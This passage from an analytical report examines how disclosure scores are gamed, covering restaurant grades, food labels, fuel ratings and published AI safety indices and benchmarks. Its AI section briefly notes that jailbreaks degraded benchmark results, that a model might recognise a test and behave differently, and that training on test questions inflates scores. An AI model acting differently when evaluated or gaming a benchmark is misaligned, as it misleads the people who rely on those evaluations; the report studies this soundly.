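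In *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*, Makofske (2022) found that restaurants with exactly 10 points from serious violations had hardly any minor violations on record until 2013, when the number rose sharply. He estimates that inspectors had been leaving out 90% of these restaurants' minor violations. The restaurants are unlikely to have caused the pattern themselves, because they would have had to be unusually good at avoiding minor violations only when their serious violations put them on the edge of a B.

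In 2017, Los Angeles tried to address its own cluster of scores at 90 by deducting 3 extra points when a restaurant had more than one 4-point violation. For some violations, though, inspectors can deduct either 2 or 4 points depending on severity. A restaurant with two 4-point violations and no others now scores 100 − 8 − 3 = 89, a B. If the inspector marks one of them as a 2, it scores 94 and keeps its A. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the new rule put the grade at risk.

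Replacing the inspectors who relax their scoring most at a grade threshold might make matters worse. Makofske found that these inspectors were generally stricter than their colleagues when no grade was at stake. Inspectors who ignored the threshold often gave everyone the smaller deduction.

### What the checks cost

Inspections are expensive because someone has to make every visit. Los Angeles estimated that one extra inspection cost $161 in 1998. At about 2.1 visits a year to each of 22,652 restaurants, that comes to about $7.7 million a year, or $340 per restaurant. New York City spent $3.2 million to introduce grades, which raised its food safety budget by about 19%. Payroll records and hospital bills already exist for other purposes, so using them costs far less, but they cover only what someone had to pay for.

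| Check | Cost | Gaming it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Low | Inflated staffing, extra staff around an inspection | How well staff treat residents |
| Hospital bills | Low | Serious injuries that a home did not report | Injuries treated in the home |
| Air monitors | Equipment and upkeep at each site | Cuts in pollution that exist only on paper | Which plant misreported |
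| First-digit test | Almost nothing | Invented figures | Figures all reduced by the same proportion |
| Inspectors | About $340 per restaurant a year | False claims by the owner | Leniency by the inspector |

Checking the inspectors takes additional resources. Los Angeles sent a second inspector to some restaurants at random to guard against bribery and altered scores, but scores still clustered at 90. In New York, Ho found that resolving disputes over grades took inspectors away from restaurants with more serious hazards.

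As a cheaper remedy, Makofske suggests printing the numerical score next to the letter, as Georgia does. Customers could then see that a 90 is almost the same as an 89, so inspectors would have less reason to add the last point. However, the letter would still change at 90, and some customers would look only at the letter.

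## When does a metric improve the product, and when only the score?

A disclosure metric mostly improves the product when a firm can make real improvements cheaply and can't easily fake them. When the figure is easier to change than the product, much of the gain is only in the score. The table compares the main cases discussed so far and adds calorie counts on English menus.

| Case | Buyer response | Real product change | Gaming found | Who measures | Strength of evidence |
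|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's warning octagons | Clear for cereal, absent for some foods | Less sugar and sodium, calories in solid food flat | Sweeteners in place of sugar, products just under limits | Makers | Good on purchases and recipes, weak on health |
| Israel's red labels | Varied by type of food | Local makers moved many products below a limit | Most stopped just below it | Makers | Strong on recipes, none on health |
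| Nutri-Score | Very small in shops | New French cereals and popcorn improved | Some firms removed bad grades | Makers, with an official formula | Good on shoppers, moderate on recipes |
| English menu calories | Too small to detect | Slightly lighter menus | Not studied | Restaurants | Moderate |
| EU fuel ratings | Probably small | About a third of the official gain | About two-thirds of the gain was false | Laboratories that carmakers paid | Good on the gap, weaker on its cause |
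| US fuel ratings | Small | Minor changes near cutoffs | Hyundai and Kia overstated figures | Makers, with some official retests | Strong on clustering |
| US crash ratings | Not studied | Better protection for drivers | Some makers skipped the passenger side | An insurers' institute | Good, but few cars |
| Heart surgery report cards | Few patients used them | Deaths fell, partly for other reasons | Surgeons avoided sicker patients | States, from hospital records | Strong on selection, disputed overall |
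| Nursing-home stars | Moderate | Little sign of any | Inflated staffing, unreported falls | Homes and inspectors | Good on misreporting |
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Clear | Somewhat cleaner kitchens | Inspectors overlooked violations | County inspectors | Good on scores, weak on illness |

A strong response from buyers does not guarantee a better product. Diners in Los Angeles reacted to hygiene grades far more clearly than French shoppers reacted to Nutri-Score, yet nobody has shown that the grades prevented illness. Heart surgeons changed whom they operated on in response to report cards, even though hardly any patients read them.

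Some form of gaming appears in most rows, but the form depends on who does the measuring. Nursing homes reported their own figures, and the figures were wrong. Carmakers could not manipulate the insurers' crash test, so some strengthened only the side of the car that the institute would hit. Restaurant inspectors had to face the owner, and many ignored a violation. Food appears to involve less gaming than the other cases partly because these studies relied on the contents that makers declared, so they could not have detected a false declaration.

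The table probably overstates how often firms game a metric, because researchers favor schemes with sharp cutoffs or a scandal, which are easier to study.

### What reviews of food labels found

Food labels are the only kind of disclosure here with enough studies to pool results for both consumers and industry. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies from 11 countries and estimated the two groups' responses separately.

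| | Change | 95% confidence interval | Estimates pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers: calories | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Consumers: total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Consumers: other unhealthy choices | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Consumers: vegetables | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Industry: sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Industry: artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

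Unlike the calculation for Chile, these figures do not divide one effect between buyers and firms, because the two sets of estimates cover different nutrients. The industry figures rest on seven estimates in total, and the confidence interval for sodium only just excludes zero.

Firms did not change everything that the labels listed. *Front and center* (2018), Tufts University's announcement of its own researchers' findings, reports no significant effect on the calories, sugar, saturated fat or fibre in products, although few studies had examined this. The senior author, Dariush Mozaffarian, pointed out that sodium and trans fat are additives, which makers can alter more easily than the fat or calories already in an ingredient. He wondered whether makers would also cut added sugar. Chile's drinks and yogurts suggest that they do when a sweetener can replace it.

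The consumer estimates look too high. Many of the studies did not assign labels at random, and the restaurant studies often covered a single meal. Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*, a news item on a later review of 25 studies, reports that labels reduced the calories people chose by 1.8%, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal.

Shangguan and colleagues also found no consistent difference between types of label, or between mandatory and voluntary labels. But their search ended in 2014, before Chile's octagonal warnings or Nutri-Score existed. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, which covers research up to 2021, found that nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, compared with 1.5 for traffic-light labels. These odds ratios are weak evidence of how much people buy in real shops,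 but they suggest that the type of label matters.

Evidence on firms is also geographically narrow. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* found 39 studies of how industry responds to front-of-package labels, 21 of them from Australia and New Zealand.

### Calorie counts on menus

Since April 2022, restaurants, cafes and takeaways in England with at least 250 employees have had to print calories on their menus. The rule sets no calorie threshold, so a restaurant gets no special benefit from cutting a dish from 601 calories to 599.

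Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets*, compared about 31,000 items on the online menus of 78 chains in September 2021 and September 2022. The average item fell 2%, from 445 to 436 calories, because restaurants changed which items they offered. The items they dropped averaged 458 calories and the new ones 434, while those that stayed on the menu barely changed, from 437 to 439. Burgers lost about 100 calories on average, and sandwiches gained almost 90.

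The study had no comparison group. It also had no sales figures, so it gave every item equal weight, and a salad that few people ordered counted as much as the most popular burger.

American menus changed in a similar way. *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants* followed 59 chains from 2012 to 2019. New items averaged 457 calories before the labels and 376 afterwards, but items on sale every year rose slightly, from 369 to 373. New food items went only from 592 to 584 calories, so most of the drop among new items came from drinks, toppings and a different mix of items.

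More English customers noticed nutrition information after calorie labelling became mandatory, but most still did not. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* reports that the share of surveyed customers who noticed it rose from 16% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, and the share who used it rose from 8% to 13.5%. *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy* uses surveys of 6,578 customers leaving 330 outlets before and after the law. Customers became better at judging how many calories they had bought but did not buy significantly fewer.

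Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, used the purchase records of about 7,500 people and found no evidence of a change. Their estimate is imprecise, though. People in England had been buying about 2,350 calories a week away from home, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 471 to a rise of 280. Large chains, which the law covers, supplied only about 40% of those calories. Kalbus and colleagues also collected calorie figures just once, mostly in the summer after the law took effect, so they would not have detected a restaurant cutting the calories in an existing dish.

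The clearest fall in calories purchased comes from an American fast-food franchise. *Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals* found 73 fewer calories per transaction, or 4.7%, than the earlier trend implied. But calories per transaction then rose by about 1.2 every four weeks, which would cancel out the reduction in less than five years if it continued.

Menus and customers seem to respond by similar, small amounts. Essman and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 studies that found 15 fewer calories per menu item after compulsory labelling, close to Cochrane's 11 fewer per meal for customers. Restaurants may not respond at all to a stronger signal. New York City made chains put a warning icon on high-sodium dishes. *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants*, by Sisti and co-authors, found no fewer of those dishes on sale about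 a year later.

### Why firms respond to labels that few people read

As with carmakers, losing a few customers can cost a restaurant chain more than changing its products would. If 13.5% of diners use calorie counts and a tenth of those diners go elsewhere as a result, a chain with £500 million in annual sales loses almost £7 million of that.

Some people who read a metric also choose products for many others. In Chile, a product with even one octagonal warning label cannot be sold in any school. A supermarket could have a similar effect by giving labelled products less shelf space, though researchers would struggle to separate that effect from shoppers' own choices. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that the law should require firms to release figures in a standard format, so that consumer groups and other experts can interpret them for everyone else.

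Governments use published figures too. European carmakers began to care much more about official fuel figures once taxes and fines depended on them. A published figure can also lead officials to write a stricter rule, as trans fat labels did in the United States, and a firm may improve its product early to avoid such a rule.

Reputation matters even where no customer is choosing. Chatterji and Toffel, as described by Loewenstein and colleagues, found that companies that suddenly received poor public environmental ratings then cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. Investors use such ratings, and other researchers attribute similar results to a fear of "environmental blacklisting". A 2009 announcement named the eight doctors whom drug companies paid the most for giving talks. Their payments fell sharply the following year compared with those of the next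 eight highest earners, whose names stayed private. In both cases part of the change may be chance, because a company or doctor with an extreme result one year will often have a more ordinary one the next.

Professional pride is probably strongest where the score judges a person's skill. The best evidence for this is Kolstad's estimate that surgeons responded four times as strongly to learning their own standing as to profit. Few soft drink makers take that kind of pride in how much sugar their drinks contain.

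Manufacturers can also respond for years while buyers hardly do. Loewenstein and colleagues note that evidence that buyers react to energy labels on appliances is fairly weak. Yet after the United States required those labels, manufacturers' efforts to invent more efficient appliances followed energy prices more closely. In the European Union, so many appliances earned an A that regulators added A+ and A++.

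Disclosure can push firms in a direction that lawmakers don't want. Rules that made American companies disclose executive pay may have raised it, because many boards wanted to pay above the average. Companies compete for the approval of the people who see their disclosures, and for executive pay those people include executives.

### A simple model of the firm's choice

All of these pressures can go into one number. Let b be what a firm gains from each extra point on its published score, whether through sales, taxes, fines or pride. The firm can raise the score by improving the product by an amount q, or by gaming it by an amount g. It chooses both to make this as large as possible:

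b(q + g) − q²/(2a) − g²/(2c)

The two subtracted terms are costs, and they grow faster than the improvement does. A large a means that the firm can easily improve the product, and a large c means that it can easily game the score. The next unit of real improvement costs q/a, so the firm keeps going until that equals b, and the same holds for gaming:

q = ab and g = cb

The score rises by (a + c)b, and a fraction a/(a + c) of that gain reflects real improvement. If a = 1 and c = 3, the fraction is a quarter.

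| | a | c | b | Real gain | Gaming | Rise in score | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming is easy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| Twice the stakes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 25% |
| Better verification | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Easier to improve | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 50% |

Raising the stakes improves the product and increases gaming in the same proportion. Verification makes gaming harder, which lowers c. In this model, the product is exactly as good with verification as without it, but the score rises by 3 instead of 8. An official who judged the scheme by its average score would think verification had made things worse.

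Thresholds work differently, because the firm gains a fixed prize B for crossing and nothing for going further. If the product is a distance d from the threshold, the cheapest way to cross is to use both methods, with a/(a + c) of the distance covered by real improvement. The crossing then costs

d²/(2(a + c))

and the firm crosses only if that is less than B. Doubling the distance makes the cost four times as large, which is why products far from a limit rarely move.

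With a threshold, verification has mixed effects. Take a = 1, c = 3 and B = 2. Without verification, products up to 4 points away will cross the threshold, but one that starts a point away improves by only a quarter of a point. If verification stops gaming completely, that product has to improve by a full point. But only products up to 2 points away will now cross, so one that starts 3 points away doesn't improve at all, when it would otherwise have improved by 0.75. If products are spread evenly over the range, these effects cancel out exactly, and the total real improvement is proportional to aB whatever c is. Verification still makes the label accurate, so buyers can rely on it.

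### Work that the metric leaves out

The model so far leaves out qualities that the score ignores. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding the score can make those qualities worse. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A teacher's attention is limited, so a bonus for basic skills takes time away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not cover.

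In the formal model, the burden on a worker depends on the total attention that all the tasks take. Paying more for one task then discourages work on the others, because the worker could spend that time on the better-paid one. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. In some cases the best contract pays a fixed wage, even when good measurements are available.

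Carmakers that strengthened only the driver's side fit this pattern. For a disclosure metric, the equivalent of a fixed wage would be not publishing the figure, and a regulator might reasonably choose that when a narrow score would draw effort away from something more important.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest two ways to keep strong incentives. One is to split the work, so that one teacher covers basic skills and another covers higher-level thinking. That would be difficult for a cereal, because one recipe determines its sugar, salt and taste. The other is to restrict the worker's alternatives instead of rewarding the right choice, which is roughly what American regulators did when they acted directly against partially hydrogenated oils.

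### Should a score give less weight to what firms can fake?

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in past data will usually break down when people start to rely on it "for control purposes". The FORRT glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces the better-known version to Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Strathern's version is too strong for the cases in the table. Sugar content was still a good measure of sugar after Chile made it a target. Gaming also leaves the ranking of products correct if every firm does it to the same degree. In the model, if c is the same for all firms, every score rises by the same amount. European fuel ratings came close to this. The gap between official and actual fuel use widened for every major brand, but the spread between individual cars hardly changed, so a buyer could still tell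 which of two ordinary cars used less fuel even though both figures were wrong. The ratings were much less useful to regulators who needed to know actual emissions.

Comparisons suffer when some firms find gaming easier than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study what a decision-maker, such as a bank reading credit data, should do about that. The bank sees only a figure that borrowers can inflate:

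figure = natural level + gaming ability × weight

The weight is how strongly the bank's decision depends on the figure. This is the same as g = cb, with a different c for each borrower.

In Frankel and Kartik's example, a bank that has never used the data finds that each extra point is worth one point of creditworthiness, so it sets the weight at 1. Borrowers start inflating the figure, each point becomes worth less, and the bank lowers the weight. The process settles at 0.7, where the weight matches what a point is then worth. Frankel and Kartik show that the bank does better by committing to an even lower weight, such as 0.6. A point is then worth about 0.75, so the bank is deliberately ignoring some information, but borrowers have less reason to inflate the figure, which makes it more accurate.

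The size of the benefit varies from case to case. Suppose that natural levels have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to gaming ability, and that gaming is just strong enough for the weight to settle at 0.7. The average squared error is then 0.87 with a weight of 1, 0.30 with 0.7 and 0.27 with 0.6. In this example, most of the gain comes from allowing for manipulation at all, and committing to 0.6 adds a little more.

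That commitment is hard to keep in a competitive market, because a bank that ignores useful data loses good customers to one that doesn't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government could step in. It could do so with an official score, since a regulator can write the weights into law.

Real scores usually combine several measures. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the problem to an organisation that sees many features of a person or firm and publishes one number. In the model, a firm distorts each feature in proportion to its weight in the score and to the firm's ability to distort it. The most accurate score gives some features less weight than they seem to warrant and others more, so that the total is still right on average. A feature should lose more weight if firms differ widely in how easily they can distort it. For nursing home ratings, that would mean relying less on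 self-reported measures and more on inspections, and the American star ratings do start from the inspection.

Ball's result holds only if readers see just the total score. If they could also see the separate features, they would give the easily distorted ones their full weight again, and firms would go back to distorting them. Publishing the parts of a score can therefore make the score less accurate, at least in theory. This conclusion is awkward for disclosure laws, but it is weaker if outsiders need the separate figures to catch false ones.

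Frankel and Kartik, and Ball, also assume that everything firms do in response is waste. For food labels, though, much of the response is what lawmakers wanted. Lowering the weight on a feature reduces b, which reduces both gaming and real improvement. A regulator who wants accurate information would cut the weight on sugar if makers differed in how easily they could disguise it, but one who wants less sugar in food might keep the weight high and accept some gaming.

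### How well does the model fit the cases?

The prediction about thresholds fits the evidence best. Israeli manufacturers brought products that were just over a limit below it and left those far above it unchanged. In Chile, yogurt manufacturers could get under the limit more cheaply than cookie manufacturers could.

Higher stakes also seem to increase both kinds of response. In Europe, official fuel use improved much faster once taxes and fines depended on it. Real fuel use improved only about a third as much, which in the model would make c nearly twice a. Nursing homes with more to gain from extra stars raised their self-reported scores more, but researchers found no matching improvement in inspection results.

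Verification had roughly the effect the model implies. When Medicare switched to payroll records, reported staffing fell, and Europe's new vehicle test narrowed the gap between official and real fuel use. There is no good evidence in either case that the check itself improved the product. Better checks could still help in the longer run, because buyers and officials may give more weight to a score they trust, which would raise b.

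Other cases do not fit:

- After Chile tightened its sodium limit, sausage makers neither met the new limit nor went back to their old recipes. In the model, a firm that cannot reach a threshold has no reason to keep any improvement. Changing a recipe may be a one-off cost, so that a maker who has paid it has little reason to change back.
- The nutritional quality of American brands fell relative to unlabelled products after the 1990 law. The model allows for this only if b is negative, as it would be if shoppers thought that healthier food tasted worse.
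- Surgeons who turned away sick patients did more than waste effort on a misleading score. They may have harmed people who never appeared in it, and the model has no term for that.
- Restaurant owners did not have to do anything to benefit from a lenient inspector. The inspector decided how easy the grade was to game, so sending an outsider did not lower c as much as the model would suggest.
- Danone removed its Nutri-Score grade instead of improving the yogurt or the score. A firm in the model cannot leave.

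The model also requires a clear line between q and g, which is hard to draw for sweeteners. Whether a diet soda counts as q or g depends on sweeteners' long-term effects, and the evidence on those is unsettled.

It is also easy to make the model fit after the event by assuming that c was high wherever gaming turned up. A fair test requires estimates of a and c before the metric takes effect, which is possible for some products. Food scientists knew that cookies need sugar for bulk, and anyone could see that nursing homes reported their own falls while hospitals kept separate bills. The stakes are harder to estimate in advance. A regulator in 1990 could have worked out how much money a surgeon would lose from a bad report card, but had no way to know that pride would matter more.

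## What do published AI safety scores measure, and do companies respond to them?

Published AI safety scores measure either what a company does and discloses or how one of its models responds to test prompts. Neither measures harm directly. Companies respond by disclosing more, at least for a while, but there is little evidence that the scores have made their models safer. New laws and fierce competition affected the same companies over the same years, so the effect of the scores is hard to isolate.

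The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index score companies' conduct, such as whether a company protects staff who report dangers. Other measures, such as AILuminate, test a model's behaviour by giving it prompts and counting the harmful answers. The AI Safety Index also counts some test results, including those from *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a set of five safety tests first run on 24 models.

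Newer tests measure the cost of misusing a model and the model's effects on people. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to make each of four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, uses 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models to produce an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. The ten models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how well they avoided harmful behaviour but by only 15.9 in how helpful they were, so their ranking depends partly on how much weight each quality gets.

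### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since November 2024. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when a model is dangerous and what to do about it. Existential safety means preparing for future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

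The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies 35 questions about matters they rarely disclose, such as their ties to outside testers. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and weighted the six domains equally in the overall grade.

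| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F | No |
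| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F | No |

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may mean very little. The company scored 0.02 points below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and the text of the full report still gives its grade as a C+.

AI companies can't easily aim for these thresholds, however, because the seven reviewers choose their own weights and their individual grades stay confidential. A cereal maker, by contrast, could calculate that removing half a gram of sugar would earn a better Nutri-Score. The drawback of letting reviewers choose their own weights is that a grade can change because their priorities changed.

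A reader less worried about existential risk would also grade the companies differently. Without that domain, Anthropic's average would rise to about 2.9, a B-. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and the institute lists that statement among its own projects. A company that disagrees with the institute about the risk will lose marks for it, though this does not make the grades wrong.

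More seriously, the Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently check companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Nursing-home ratings had the same weakness. The reviewers also found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

### What would raise a company's grade?

The index's website lists steps that would improve each company's future score "with relatively modest effort". Some do require only modest effort. The Future of Life Institute tells Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a safety framework and a whistleblower protection policy, which a few people could write within weeks. Other steps would be much harder. The institute tells xAI to build a substantial safety team, and it wants Anthropic to restore its earlier promise to pause development, which could mean falling behind its rivals.

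A company that publishes a policy but doesn't follow it is gaming the score rather than improving. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They saw a similar mismatch between policy and track record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Expert reviewers can therefore catch some unfollowed policies that a checklist would miss, but only when the evidence is public.

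Answering the institute's survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company can earn some credit by cooperating with its graders, regardless of how its models behave.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have scored the companies that make these models on transparency. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores each company by how many of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover what went into the model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after release.

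The index measures openness, not safety. In 2024, for example, several companies gained points by stating that they used no human labour to create their training data. But some of the disclosures it scores would help outsiders judge safety claims. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and a model trained on the questions can score well from memory.

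| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Contacted companies that submitted reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Not requested |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 74% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 30% |

The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the best evidence that a score changes what AI companies do. The researchers had gathered public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked companies to submit reports. The companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and this information earned three smaller developers about half of their points. Because the companies disclosed it in response to the request, the link between the index and their behavior is much clearer than when a company changes a policy for its own reasons. But part of the rise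 in the average score came from the new way of collecting information, and the list of companies also changed.

The 2025 fall is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators and raised the standard for several of them, so an unchanged company could have scored lower. The new rules don't explain the whole fall, though. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2025, after disclosing them in 2024. Two companies, IBM and Writer, improved under the harder rules, while Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37.

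A company's effort also affects its score. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. The gap may exist because more open companies are more willing to write reports, but Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored higher when they engaged more with the researchers about their disclosures.

The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to be at the top.

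### AILuminate

MLCommons is a consortium of technology companies and researchers that sets standard tests for AI. Its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and weapons of mass destruction. According to MLCommons, each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. Other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the rules, and the grade depends on how often that happens compared with a reference system. MLCommons builds the reference from the two safest small models that anyone can download.

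Suppose the reference system gives 240 bad answers to the 12,000 hidden prompts:

| Grade | Rule | Bad answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | Fewer than 120 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times | More than 720 |

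One "Good" system can give three times as many bad answers as another. Most grades are relative to a reference, so a system that never changes could drop a grade when the reference improves. Relative grading avoids the crowding at the top grade that happened with European appliance labels.

Hidden prompts stop a developer from training a model on the exact questions. When MLCommons launched its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024, developers had seen neither the prompts nor the model that judges the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others to test a Gemini model on confidential questions. Secrecy does not help if a model recognises the style of a test and behaves differently. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also forbid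 anyone to publicise unofficial results, so a company can't advertise a good practice score.

Developers can refuse to take part. The French results page of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose makers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave their results out. Naming these systems is an improvement on Nutri-Score, where shoppers have to notice for themselves that a yogurt no longer carries the logo.

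The same page warns that a good grade means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote all the prompts, and the test uses single questions and answers, so it misses harms that develop over a long conversation. It also assumes a fairly unsophisticated user.

More determined users try to get around a model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use. When MLCommons tried jailbreaks on 39 models, none scored as well as it had in the ordinary test. But MLCommons withheld the models' names from this draft version, so the results could not drive customers away from any particular company.

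A company's conduct and its models' behaviour can be rated very differently. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, yet one of its systems earned a "Very Good" in the French test. The comparison is loose, because the system was an older model with a separate filter on its answers, and the index's reviewers thought poorly of Mistral's results on other safety tests. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once they have their own copy. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework or why its transparency score fell so far.

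### What changed between editions, and why?

The clearest effect of the AI Safety Index is that companies answer its survey, which would not exist without the index. Five companies took part in December 2025, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced as a first. Five also answered in 2026, but not the same five, because xAI, which had responded before, did not. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the participation "shows that they care". But taking part also earns credit in the index, so it is weak evidence of how much the companies care about safety.

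Safety frameworks are a more important change. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller versions. The Future of Life Institute connects this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. xAI's case supports that view, because the company updated its framework even though it had stopped answering the survey and dropped from fourth place to seventh. But the law can't be the whole explanation, because several of these companies had already voluntarily promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

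Over the same period, the four leading American developers backed away from their promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to stop if a model came close to certain danger levels, whatever their rivals did, but by July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped those pledges. Anthropic's new policy treats a pause as something to consider, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's also lets it adjust its requirements if others release risky systems without similar safeguards.

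One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its framework still got a B-, the highest grade in that domain, and its overall grade stayed at C+. Reviewers credited the framework's detailed thresholds and plans for outside review. A combined score lets a company offset a weaker promise with better documentation, much as a cereal maker can offset sugar with fibre under Nutri-Score.

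Competition is the most likely cause of the weaker pledges, since some of the new policies explicitly mention competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they support the option of a pause if other leading companies in several countries stop at the same time. A company may sincerely want everyone to stop but be unwilling to stop alone, or it may be using its rivals as an excuse. We can't tell which from the published policies. The prospect of a lower grade was not enough to keep any of the four companies to its promise.

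Changes in rank are even harder to explain. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but reviewers also noticed a change in its attitude after a leadership reshuffle. xAI's fall partly reflects reports that its Grok chatbot generated sexual images of children. The 2026 edition also added indicators for major safety incidents and military use and had a new reviewer, so a company could move up or down without changing anything.

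There is no comparison group to separate these causes. Israel's food labels had one because foreign producers had little to lose from them. The AI Safety Index covers nearly all the leading developers, and the American ones face the same laws and rivals at the same time. The institute could learn more by choosing at random which recommendations to publicise for each company, then checking whether companies were more likely to act on those. With nine companies, it would need many editions to get a clear answer.

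### Who acts on the scores?

The Future of Life Institute says its index aims to create "reputational pressure" on companies. That pressure works only if people who matter to a company read the grades, or the company thinks they do.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people stop using a chatbot after its maker gets a bad grade. The evidence on food and cars suggests that few would. Business customers may be more likely to respond, because many of them already check their suppliers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the index for judging a vendor's governance but not for ranking products. In February MLCommons (2026) announced a risk label for non-specialists and invited organisations to use its benchmarks when choosing suppliers. Neither source reports how many buyers use the index or the benchmarks this way.

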